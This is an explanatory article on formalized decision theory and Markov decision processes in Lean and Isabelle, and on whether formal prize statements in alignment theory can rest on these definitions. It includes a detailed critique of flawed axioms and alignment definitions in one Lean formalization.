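# Agents, utility and decision theory in proof assistants: what has been formalized, and whether prize statements can rest on it

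## What does a proof assistant check, and what does it leave to people?

A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is a program that lets people write mathematics in a formal language and checks every step of every proof. *Mathematics, AI, and Formalization* (Lee, 2026) recounts how mathematicians have used such programs to remove doubt about very long proofs, and how engineers use them to verify processors, compilers and operating systems. AI systems now write proofs in proof assistants too.

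AI alignment theory is the mathematical study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Its open problems concern agents (systems that choose actions), the utilities by which agents rank outcomes, the probabilities they assign, and how they reason about themselves and each other. Someone who wants to pay for progress on such a problem could state it in a proof assistant and offer a prize for a proof. The proof assistant would then do at least part of the judging.

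### A theorem read line by line

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) introduces the proof assistant Lean with a small file about the natural numbers. A version of it follows.

```lean
inductive N where
  | zero : N
  | succ : N → N

def add : N → N → N
  | m, N.zero   => m
  | m, N.succ n => N.succ (add m n)

theorem add_zero (n : N) : add N.zero n = n := by
  induction n with
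  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [add, ih]
```

The first block defines a number as either zero or the successor of a number, and nothing else. The second block defines addition by recursion on the second argument: m + 0 is m, and m + (n + 1) is (m + n) + 1. The line that begins with "theorem" contains the statement, which ends at ":=" and means that 0 + n = n for every number n. The definition gives m + 0 = m directly, but 0 + n = n needs a proof.

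The last three lines contain that argument, which is the proof. Each line is a tactic, a command that replaces the current goal with simpler ones. The tactic "induction" splits the claim into the case of zero and the case of a successor k + 1, where "ih" is the assumption that 0 + k = k. For zero, both sides compute to the same thing, so "rfl" closes the goal. For k + 1, "rw" rewrites 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1 and then, using "ih", as k + 1.

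If we change only the second clause of the definition, so that it gives N.succ n instead of N.succ (add m n), then m + (n + 1) is n + 1, and the sum of 3 and 2 is 2. The theorem is still true, with an even shorter proof, and Lean accepts it. Lean does not check that a function named "add" performs addition, or that a theorem's name matches its statement. Yang and colleagues use "add_zero" for 0 + n = n, while Lean's own library uses it for n + 0 = n.

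### Kernel, axioms and gaps

Tactics are programs, some of them large, and they can contain bugs. These bugs do little harm, because a tactic only proposes a proof, which the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression, so the kernel checks that the expression has that type. A kernel is small enough for other people to write their own. On the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* page, at least six checkers accept the complete export of Lean's main library, a file of 112 million lines. The fastest takes about a minute. Kernels have had faults too, but faulty definitions are a much more common problem.

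An axiom is a claim that the system accepts without proof. Lean lets users add their own axioms, but *Axioms*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, warns that a false axiom undermines every proof that uses it. Lean's documentation lists three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean needs. "propext" makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. "Classical.choice" picks an element from any non-empty type. "Quot.sound" makes related elements equal once the user has decided to treat them as the same.

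A user who cannot yet prove a statement can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean accepts the statement with a warning. Kyle Miller explained in a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive that "sorry" uses an axiom from which anything follows, and that users treat it as a gap only by convention. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows its double check mark beside a theorem even when an earlier lemma rests on "sorry". The command "#print axioms" reveals the gap by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other results.

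The same chapter advises users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks, up to tools that compare a submission with its target. All of these checks test validity and assume that the formal statement says what its author meant. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, makes the same point in a lecture on the benefits of checked proofs: "You would still need to review the definitions!"

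To confirm that a checked theorem means what people say it means, a reader must accept or inspect its trusted base, which consists of the kernel, the axioms, the statement, and every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The trusted base excludes the proof and any lemmas that serve only the proof, which can save a lot of reading. For example, the Odd Order theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means roughly that it can be built up from commutative pieces. The formal proof in Rocq, another proof assistant, fills a library of about 150,000 lines, but the project includes one short file that states the theorem in bare logic, without special notation or arguments that the system fills in silently. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which compares this development with a Lean version, describes the file as minimal and self-contained.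 Someone who knows the logic can judge the statement without learning the library.

### What a library adds

The definition of addition above took three lines, and an author could define an agent just as freely in a one-off file. This would be an ad hoc definition, meaning one that a single project writes for itself because no library supplies it. A library is a maintained, shared collection of definitions and theorems that other projects import.

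The most obvious benefit of a library is reuse, but its lemmas matter more for checking that a statement means what it should. The faulty addition satisfies both 0 + n = n and n + 0 = n, but it isn't commutative, since 3 + 2 is 2 and 2 + 3 is 3. Anyone who tried to prove the usual dozen facts about addition would find the error within minutes. Libraries are full of such facts. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, has many lemmas that no textbook would print as theorems. They exist so that later proofs can use a definition without unfolding it, but each one is also a small test of the definition.

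*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that people must also review every contribution, and that dozens of programs called linters search the code for common pitfalls. One prototype linter flags subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean gives 0 when the result would be negative. Rothgang counts 28 maintainers, the only people who can admit new material, and 32 other reviewers. Formalizations also need maintenance, because proof assistants change and old files break. Eberl, in *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, gives the example of Jeremy Avigad's formalization of the prime number theorem, which never entered the shared archive and stopped working.

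Libraries differ in how much assurance they give. The Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), the shared collection for the proof assistant Isabelle, is, by its own description, organized like a scientific journal, with refereed submissions. Eberl, one of its editors, compares it instead to a data repository, and says that the editors ask that an entry formalize what it claims to but lack the time and expertise to guarantee that it does. Most entries are not used by any other entry. A definition in such an entry has been checked by the kernel and read by an editor, and it will keep working, but its only tests may be the lemmas its author chose to prove. In this respect it can be closer to an ad hoc definition than to a Mathlib one.

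Mathlib's maintainers prefer very general definitions, which serve many users but which a reader from outside the field may not recognize. For example, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, only of a module, which is more general. Rothgang remarks that its definition of a manifold is more general than in any textbook.

### Four proof assistants

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research. Most of the mathematics formalized in Lean is in Mathlib, a single library whose parts have to work together. *Growing Mathlib* reported that Mathlib had 1.9 million lines in August 2025, and *The Shape of Math To Come* gave a figure of roughly 2 million for October 2025. By August 2026, Rothgang counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in Mathlib, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors.

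Isabelle dates from 1986. Its users mostly work in higher-order logic (hence the name Isabelle/HOL), which is simpler and less expressive than the logics of Lean and Rocq but supports strong automation. A curated core library comes with the program, and nearly everything else goes to the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), whose 2025 edition held 929 articles and 5.3 million lines.

Rocq, which was called Coq until recently, has a logic close to Lean's. Its users proved the four colour theorem and the Odd Order theorem in it and built CompCert, a verified C compiler. Its Mathematical Components library has only about 150,000 lines. All Rocq packages together are much larger than the AFP, according to Eberl, but they are scattered, partly incompatible and full of duplicates.

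HOL4 uses a higher-order logic close to that of Isabelle/HOL. In *Size of lean/mathlib*, a forum thread about how to compare libraries, Huch (2025) lists HOL4 as one of eight systems with more than a million lines.

A library's size is a poor guide to what it contains. Huch and the Mathlib developers could not agree in that thread on what should count as a theorem, and Baanen and colleagues note that about half of the AFP's articles analyse or verify particular algorithms. A large library also doesn't have to cover every subject. Rothgang calls Mathlib's scope controversial and says it is limited in practice by what the maintainers know and have time to review. Rothgang mentions combinatorial game theory and computability among the test cases, and decision theory could easily fall outside such limits.

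### Mass functions, measures and computable functions

Almost every statement about an uncertain agent needs a definition of probability, and two are standard. One is the probability mass function, which gives each point a weight of at least 0, with weights that sum to 1. Only countably many points can have positive weight, which is enough for a die or a lottery over a list of prizes.

A mass function is not enough to describe a fair coin tossed forever. The chance of matching a given infinite sequence for n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so every single sequence has probability 0. Yet the set of all sequences that begin with heads has probability 1/2, which cannot be found by adding zero weights. A probability measure assigns numbers to sets of points instead. It assigns 1 to the whole space, and the number for a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their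 numbers. Every mass function yields a measure by adding the weights in each set, but many measures do not come from a mass function. In general, a measure is defined only on certain sets, called measurable, and a proof must show that each function it uses respects this restriction.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that two algorithms that learn from trial and error converge to the right answer with probability 1. The proof represents probability in two ways. For the finite set of states, Zhang defined StochasticVec, a list of non-negative numbers with sum 1. The algorithms run forever, so the final theorem concerns infinite paths, and for these Zhang used Mathlib's type of probability measures. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem connects the two. From a starting distribution and a rule for the next step, it builds a measure on infinite paths that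 agrees with step-by-step calculation on every finite stretch. Zhang knew of no earlier theoretical work on such algorithms that had checked all the measurability conditions. Mathlib's name "IsMarkovKernel" can mislead readers, because it means only that a map assigns a probability measure to each input. Zhang warns that it has nothing to do with the Markov property, by which the next state depends only on the present one.

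A function on the natural numbers is computable if some program returns the function's value at n for every input n. Many functions are not computable. The best-known example returns 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it runs forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program computes it. A user can still define this function in Lean, because the axiom of choice allows a definition by cases on any proposition, whether or not a program can decide it.

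Lean requires the word "noncomputable" before a definition from which it cannot produce running code, even if the function being defined is computable. For example, the function that is constantly 1 if there are infinitely many twin primes and constantly 0 otherwise is computable, since a one-line program computes it in either case, though nobody knows which program. Its definition by cases in Lean still needs the label. Mathlib has a separate predicate for computability in Turing's sense. An author who means "an agent that some program can run" has to use that predicate, because a statement that only requires a function from observations to actions also admits agents that no computer could run.

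### Why a prize-giver would want a formal statement

Proofs are hard to judge. Yang and colleagues point out that nearly all problems in a well-known American school competition have numerical answers, which anyone can compare with the key, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems do. Somebody has to read the proof, and readers may not reach a verdict. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, relied on computer checks of 23,000 inequalities. According to Lee, the *Annals of Mathematics* accepted the proof with 99% certainty that it was correct. Hales and a team of 22 others then completed a formal proof in 2014.

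With a formal statement, a prize-giver does not need referees of this kind. Any neutral party can run the checker without understanding the proof, and an unknown contestant's proof is checked in the same way as a famous one's. But the prize-giver can no longer reject a proof for being unimpressive. A referee can send back a proof that exploits a slip in the wording of the statement, whereas the kernel will accept it, just as it accepts 0 + n = n for an "addition" that does not add. The prize-giver therefore has to decide what deserves the money when writing the statement, before anyone has seen a proof.

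Careful definitions matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Zhang found in November 2025 that language models were mostly good at proving statements that people had already formalized, and thought that they still couldn't turn informal claims into precise formal ones. By August 2026, according to Rothgang, AI systems had formalized results including the Odd Order theorem and the Green–Tao theorem on primes. A contestant with such tools can try many ways to prove a statement, including any that a careless definition allows.

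A prize statement in alignment theory would need definitions of agents, utility, probability over programs and self-reference. Do proof assistant libraries already contain these definitions? Where they don't, can a proof pass the kernel's check without achieving what the prize was meant to reward?

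## How far have expected utility and decision theory been formalized?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. Its central theorem, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), gives conditions under which an agent chooses as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always picked the option with the highest average utility. The theorem is the usual justification for describing an agent by a utility function, so a prize statement about agents may well depend on it. People have formalized it at least twice, in Isabelle and in Lean.

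### The theorem on an example

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) uses the example of an agent who ranks holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village. A lottery is a probability distribution over these outcomes, written as three numbers. Let p = (0.7, 0.3, 0), a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of Rome, and let q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). To mix p and q with weight 0.6, the agent plays p with probability 0.6 and q otherwise. The chance of Paris is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is also a lottery.

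Write p ≽ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q if it finds p strictly better, and p ~ q if it finds them equally good. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: for every lottery r and every weight α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

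Independence is the controversial axiom. If the agent gets r with the same probability whichever option it chooses, r should not affect which option it prefers. People's choices often violate this axiom in a well-known experiment, the Allais paradox.

When the set of outcomes is finite and nonempty, the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q. The expected utility of p is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes x.

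The proof gives the best outcome, say Paris, utility 1 and the worst, say the village, utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between Paris and the village is exactly as good as Rome. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of Paris, then Rome has utility 0.7. In the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), independence lets us replace the 30% chance of Rome with a 30% chance of the equivalent gamble, which moves 0.21 to Paris and 0.09 to the village. The lottery is therefore as good as a 0.71 chance of Paris and a 0.29 chance of the village, and 0.71 is also its expected utility. Every lottery reduces to a chance of Paris in this way, and a bigger chance is better. Since 0.71 is greater than 0.7, this agent would slightly prefer the lottery to a certain trip to Rome.

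Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant preserves the preferences they represent, and no other change does. Li illustrates this by multiplying by 4 and adding 1, and prints the new utilities of Paris, Rome and the village as 5, 3.5 and 1, but Rome's should be 3.8. With 3.5, Rome would be as good as a 62.5% chance of Paris, which is a different preference. Lean checks the theorem about such changes but not the example in the text beside it.

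### The Isabelle version

The older formalization is the Archive of Formal Proofs entry *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018). A document generated from the entry, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026), lists its definitions and statements.

A lottery in this version is a probability mass function from Isabelle's probability library. The lotteries on a set of outcomes are the mass functions that give positive probability only to members of the set. The mixture of p and q with weight α is defined by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability α, then drawing from p after heads and from q after tails. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove that, for α between 0 and 1, each outcome x has probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x) in the mixture, so a reader can check this formula instead of the procedure.

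The theorem's completeness and transitivity conditions come from an earlier entry, also by Parsert and Kaliszyk, on the First Welfare Theorem, a result in economics about the efficiency of markets. That entry defines a "rational preference" as a reflexive, transitive and complete relation on a given set.

The proof adds the other assumptions only when they are needed. It first shows, from rational preferences and independence alone, that if x ≻ y, a mixture of the two with more weight on x is strictly better, even when the set of outcomes is infinite. It then assumes that the set is finite and not empty, which guarantees a best and a worst outcome, and finally continuity, which gives each lottery an equivalent gamble between those two. The lottery's utility is the weight on the best outcome in that gamble. If the best and worst outcomes are equally good, that weight is not unique, so the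 proof sets every utility to 1.

The final theorem is an "if and only if" for finite, non-empty sets of outcomes. The definitions also make sense for infinite sets, but then there may be no best or worst outcome, and an expected utility can be infinite. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove that multiplying a utility function by a positive number gives another one for the same preferences, but they don't prove uniqueness, which would mean that all such functions are related by scaling and shifting.

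Names and comments can mislead even in a refereed entry. The theorem "is_linear" states that, given two lotteries p and q and a weight α, there is a function u such that u(αp + (1 − α)q) = αu(p) + (1 − α)u(q). The zero function satisfies this equation, so the theorem is trivial, and it doesn't mention preferences. This does no harm, because the lemma that the agent's utility is linear appears a few lines earlier. In a comment in the last file, Parsert and Kaliszyk write that the file's definition of a utility function has no proven relation to the axioms yet, but the theorem at the end of the file proves that relation.

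### One character in the independence axiom

The definition of independence in Parsert's theory file *Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* uses the range {0<..1}, which is Isabelle's notation for the numbers above 0 and up to 1. Deleting the "<" would give {0..1}, which also includes 0. The definition would still look reasonable, since 0 is a valid probability.

At weight 0, however, the mixture of p and r and the mixture of q and r are both just r, so the axiom becomes "p ≽ q if and only if r ≽ r". Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so p ≽ q for all p and q. An agent that satisfies this axiom is therefore indifferent between all lotteries, including Paris and the village.

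With this definition, it would be easy to prove that preferences which satisfy the axioms have a utility function. The agent would be indifferent between all lotteries, so any constant function would represent its preferences. A contestant could win a prize for this half of the theorem with a few lines of proof. The converse would be false whenever there are two or more outcomes, because an agent that prefers Paris to the village can maximize expected utility but cannot satisfy the axiom. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove both directions, so if they had made this mistake, they would have discovered it when they tried to prove that expected utility implies independence.

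At weight 1 the mixtures are p and q themselves, and Parsert proves that including or excluding 1 makes no difference. Parsert also proves that for all weights from 0 to 1, p ≽ q implies that the mixture of p and r is at least as good as the mixture of q and r. At weight 0 this only means that r is at least as good as r. The collapse comes entirely from the reverse implication, from the mixtures back to p and q. An author can therefore safely allow 0 if the axiom is stated with "implies", but not with "if and only if".

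### The Lean version

Li's Lean formalization makes different choices almost everywhere.

| | Parsert and Kaliszyk, in Isabelle | Li, in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | any set in the definitions; finite and non-empty in the final theorem | always a finite, non-empty type |
| Lottery | the probability library's mass functions | a new type: functions to the real numbers with values of at least 0 and sum 1 |
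| Mixture | accepts any real weight; lemmas assume a weight from 0 to 1 | needs a proof that the weight is from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | one "if and only if" | two implications, one for strict preference and one for indifference |
| Continuity | some mixture of p and r is as good as q | one mixture is strictly better than q and another strictly worse |
| Main result | the axioms hold if and only if a utility function exists | the axioms imply that a utility function exists |
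| Uniqueness | not proved | up to scaling and shifting |
| Location | Archive of Formal Proofs | Li's own repository |

Li uses an ad hoc lottery type rather than Mathlib's type of probability mass functions. Zhang's StochasticVec, from the work on reinforcement learning, is mathematically the same object as Li's lottery. Lean treats all three as different types, so a lemma about one does not apply to another until somebody writes a conversion. Li's definition is correct, and for finite sets it is easier to read than Mathlib's general one.

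Li proves that the pair of implications for independence is equivalent to the usual "if and only if" version for weights above 0 and up to 1. The proof splits into cases according to whether the agent prefers p, prefers q or is indifferent. Weight 0 must be excluded here too, because the implication for strict preference would then take p ≻ q to r ≻ r, which is impossible.

Li's appendix follows the Lean code through the construction of the utility function and the proof of its basic properties. For the remaining steps, which show that the function represents the agent's preferences, it gives only an outline in ordinary mathematics.

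### A continuity axiom that leaves only indifference

Li's continuity axiom has a more serious problem. As printed, it applies whenever p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, and it requires one mixture of p and r that is strictly better than q and another that is strictly worse, both with weights strictly between 0 and 1.

This condition allows q to be the same lottery as p. Suppose the agent strictly prefers Paris to the village. Let p and q both be a guaranteed trip to Paris, and let r be a guaranteed trip to the village. All three conditions hold, so the axiom requires some gamble between Paris and the village that is strictly better than Paris. But by independence, any such gamble is strictly worse than Paris, as Li proves in an earlier claim. This is a contradiction, so the agent cannot strictly prefer Paris to the village. The same argument works for any two lotteries, so the printed axioms allow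 only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries.

This is the same collapse as with weight 0, and it also makes the existence theorem trivial, because u can be 0 everywhere. Li presents the strict inequalities and the exclusion of weights 0 and 1 as gains in precision over the textbook axiom, but that axiom needs those weights. When q equals p, the mixture exactly as good as q is the one with weight 1. The problem does not arise in Li's worked example of the axiom, where q is strictly between p and r. It does appear in the proof, where Li writes that the best outcome gets utility 1 but derives the utilities with an argument that puts them all below 1.

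A small repair is to require p ≻ q and q ≻ r. The proof would then have to treat separately the cases in which q is exactly as good as p or as r. With this change, Li's existence theorem would match one half of Parsert and Kaliszyk's Isabelle theorem, and Li's uniqueness theorem would go beyond it. The uniqueness proof would not need to change, because it assumes only that two utility functions represent the same preferences. As printed, Li's existence theorem covers only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, while Parsert and Kaliszyk's covers every agent that maximizes expected utility over finitely many outcomes.

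Trying to prove that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all of Li's axioms would have revealed the error. A consistency check would not, because total indifference satisfies them all. Li reports checking utility-based preferences, but the code listing contains a proof only for independence, and the check fails for continuity. If Paris has utility 1 and the village has utility 0, a gamble between them that is better than Paris needs a chance of Paris greater than 1. Parsert and Kaliszyk had to prove the corresponding fact because it is part of the converse half of their theorem. The converse would provide this check even if the file were not in a refereed archive, but it can miss other errors. For example, the set of lotteries appears on both sides of the "if and only if", so both halves could still be true if its definition mistakenly left out every lottery that can yield a particular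 outcome.

### Definitions of alignment built on the theorem

Li also defines what it means for an AI system's preferences to be aligned with human ones. A prize statement in alignment theory might need such a definition. Li's definition adds conditions to the four axioms, including two about safety and deference to humans.

The safety condition is meant to make the AI avoid catastrophes. It requires that for every lottery with a positive chance of a catastrophic outcome, there is some lottery the AI weakly prefers to it. Li describes this in the explanation as some other lottery, but the code allows it to be the same one. Every AI that satisfies the axioms weakly prefers each lottery to itself, so it meets the condition even if it seeks catastrophes.

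The code states the deference condition backwards. According to Li's explanation, the AI should prefer p to q if humans prefer p to every lottery to which they prefer q. The code instead assumes that humans prefer q to every lottery to which they prefer p. If the humans' preferences are complete and transitive, this means they rank q at least as high as p, yet the condition makes the AI rank p at least as high as q. An AI that reverses the human ranking therefore satisfies the condition, while one that shares the ranking fails it unless the humans are indifferent between everything.

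With the continuity axiom as printed, the definition admits only an AI that is indifferent between all lotteries and so regards a guaranteed catastrophe as no worse than anything else. Lean still accepts the definition because it is well formed.

A later listing contains a different kind of error, an axiom that leads to a contradiction. Li models a learned reward function as a structure with a utility function and a preference relation. The axiom states that if a model fits a non-empty set of human comparisons that do not directly contradict each other, its preference relation is complete and transitive. Li's formula for the relation compares expected utilities, but Lean treats a formula in that position as a default that users can replace. Suppose that humans prefer lottery a to a different lottery b in the data set, and that a model's relation holds for that pair and no other. The model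 fits the data, so by the axiom its relation is complete and a must be at least as good as itself. But the relation doesn't hold between a and itself, so a contestant who could use the axiom could prove any statement. The default formula needs no axiom, because comparisons between real numbers are always complete and transitive.

The printed proofs of existence and uniqueness do not use this axiom, and the command `#print axioms` would list it for any theorem that does. No command would flag the safety and deference conditions, because they are ordinary definitions. Li also includes a function meant to compute utilities from preferences, but labels it a placeholder, and it returns 0 for every outcome. A later function calls it, and the comments beside that function list outputs of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.65 for three stocks, which the code cannot produce.

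### Decision theory beyond expected utility

Parsert and Kaliszyk list the related formalizations they knew of, the newest from 2018. Most concern groups or markets. The list includes several formalizations of Arrow's theorem and other results on voting, proofs that certain games have equilibria, a Rocq library for algorithmic game theory, and work on auctions and the pricing of financial products. Apart from their own entry, they knew of only one formalization that used expected utility, Manuel Eberl's work on voting rules that involve chance. None of the listed works concerns a theory other than expected utility of how a single agent should decide. Li names several such theories as future work, including prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, which both relax independence to fit how people behave.

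The best-known extension is Savage's theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent is told the probabilities, whereas Savage's agent chooses between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Savage derives both a utility function and a probability for each event from the agent's preferences. A formalizer cannot simply reuse a library's probability measures, because Savage's probabilities add up for finitely many non-overlapping events but might not for countably many, as the standard definition of a measure requires. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent's preferences are between propositions, including propositions about its own actions, so neither lotteries nor acts are the right starting point.

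Incomplete preferences are closer to the existing work. An agent may have no view on whether p or q is better, and a single utility function can't represent that. The usual representation is a set of utility functions, where the agent finds p at least as good as q when p's expected utility is at least q's under every function in the set. The Isabelle entry is a better base for this than Li's code, because the imported definition of a rational preference extends a weaker one without completeness, and independence and continuity are separate definitions that apply to any relation. Li puts all the axioms into a single structure, so dropping completeness requires writing a new one. The new structure should still exclude weight 0, since the collapse requires only that every lottery be at least as good as itself.

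Causal, evidential and functional decision theory disagree about which lottery an action amounts to, a question that must be answered before the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be applied to the action. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that utility equals money.

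An evidential decision theorist uses probabilities conditional on the action. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal decision theorist argues that the choice can no longer change what is in the box, so taking both adds $1,000 whatever the probability that the box is full. A functional decision theorist considers what would follow if their decision procedure, which the predictor has modelled, gave each answer, and takes one box.

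All three agents maximize expected utility, and the theorem holds for each. Neither formalization of it distinguishes them, because both begin with lotteries whose probabilities are already fixed. To state a result about causal decision theory, an author would need a causal model, with variables, equations that connect them, and an operation that sets a variable from outside. Functional decision theory needs more, because the agent has to reason about what would be true if a program returned an answer that it does not in fact return. This kind of reasoning has no agreed mathematical definition, even on paper, so a formalizer would have to choose one.

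## How far have Markov decision processes been formalized?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a single choice between lotteries. Most agents make many choices, and each choice affects their later options. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which is also the usual starting point in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean all have formalizations of MDPs. These differ in what counts as a policy, how they define its value, and which other policies they compare it with when they call it "optimal".

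### Two states, A and B

An MDP has a set of states and, for each state, a set of available actions. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a real-valued reward r(s, a). The probability of each possible next state depends only on s and a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it never randomizes, and stationary if its choice depends only on the current state, not on the time or on earlier events.

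A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps from now by γᵏ. The value of a policy in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on.

Suppose there are two states, A and B. In A the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to B, for a reward of 0. In B its only action gives a reward of 2 and keeps it there. With γ = 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and being in B is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Moving from A gives no immediate reward and puts the agent in B one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.

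With γ = 0.5, every policy is worth 2, including one that tosses a coin at each step. With γ = 0.4, staying is better. The claim "an optimal agent moves to B" is therefore true at 0.9 and false at 0.4. At 0.5 it is true of some optimal agents and false of others, so a formal version has to specify whether it is about some optimal agent or all of them.

The Bellman equation relates the value of a policy in one state to its values in the next. For a deterministic stationary policy π,

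V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and P is the probability of the next state. For the policy that moves, this gives 18 = 0 + 0.9 × 20. The optimal values satisfy a similar equation with a maximum over actions. In A it is V(A) = max(1 + 0.9 × 18, 0 + 0.9 × 20) = max(17.2, 18) = 18.

The right-hand side of this second equation also turns any guess at the values into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd. Stefan Banach proved that a function that shrinks distances in this way has exactly one fixed point, and that applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess. This procedure is called value iteration. Starting from 0 in both states, it gives A the values 1, 1.9, 3.42 and 4.88, eventually approaching 18. Staying gives a higher value than moving in the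 first two rounds, because those rounds compute the best totals for an agent with only one or two steps left.

Policy iteration instead computes the exact value of the current policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. If it starts with "stay", it computes values of 10 and 20. Moving is worth 18 in the state where staying is worth 10, so it switches to moving there and then stops.

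### Optimality over all policies in Isabelle

The oldest Isabelle formalization of MDPs is by Johannes Hölzl. It mainly covers properties of the paths an agent can take, such as the probability of reaching a given set of states, and has no general reward function. The AFP entry *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026) builds on Hölzl's work and adds rewards. It uses a new definition of an MDP because Hölzl's does not let the agent randomize.

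Their results about rewards allow countably many states and actions and assume bounded rewards. A policy takes the list of all past states and actions, plus the current state, and returns a probability distribution over the available actions. This covers agents that remember the whole history and choose at random. A policy and a starting state determine a probability measure on trajectories, which are infinite sequences of states and actions. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz construct this measure with the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Zhang also used in Lean. The value of a policy is the limit, as n grows, of its expected discounted reward over the first n steps. The optimal value in a state is the least upper bound of the values of all policies.

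The central theorem about optimal policies is short.

```isabelle
lemma thm_6_2_10:
  assumes "⋀s. finite (A s)"
  shows "∃d ∈ D_D. ν_b_opt = ν_b (mk_stationary_det d)"
```

Here A s is the set of actions available in state s, D_D is the set of deterministic rules that assign an available action to each state, and mk_stationary_det turns such a rule into a policy that applies it at every step. Both sides of the equation are functions of the starting state, so the theorem gives a single rule that is optimal from every state, which is stronger than giving a separate optimal rule for each state.

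The proof has to show that memory and randomness don't help. Given any policy and a starting state, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz construct a second policy that depends only on the time and the current state. In state s at step n, it chooses each action with the probability that the first policy chooses that action at step n, given that the state is s. Both policies then have the same probability of each state and action at each step, so their expected rewards are equal. No policy of this simpler kind can have an expected reward above the fixed point of the optimality equation, so no policy can. If each state has finitely many actions, choosing a best action in each state gives a stationary policy that reaches the fixed point.

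Without the finiteness assumption, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose there is one state with actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n gives reward 1 − 1/n. With γ = 0.9 the optimal value is 10, but no policy attains it, because there is always a slightly better action. For such cases, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that for every positive ε some deterministic stationary policy comes within ε of the optimum in every state. They also prove that if some policy attains the optimum from every state, then a deterministic stationary policy does too.

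The formalization exposed gaps in Martin Puterman's standard textbook on MDPs, which the entry follows. The main correction in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) concerns Gauss-Seidel value iteration, a variant that uses each updated value immediately. Puterman's proof assumes without argument that some rule attains a certain maximum, and it does not show that the policy the algorithm returns is close to optimal. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove both claims, but they had to change the algorithm's last step to prove the second.

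### Programs that compute optimal policies

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Verified Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes*, prove the correctness of value iteration, policy iteration and several faster variants, and generate executable programs from the definitions. These programs compute policies, which a theorem that an optimal policy exists does not provide.

Value iteration never quite reaches the optimum, so the verified version stops once the values change little enough in a round. If no value changed by more than c in the last round, the new values are within cγ/(1 − γ) of the optimal ones. To guarantee a policy within 1 of the optimum in the two-state example, the program runs until every value changes by less than about 0.056. This happens in round 36, when the values are about 17.55 and 19.55, and the program returns the policy of moving.

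The definition also has to cover useless inputs, because Isabelle's functions must return a value for every argument. If the requested error is 0 or less, the program performs one round and returns the result. The correctness theorem assumes a positive error and would be false without that assumption.

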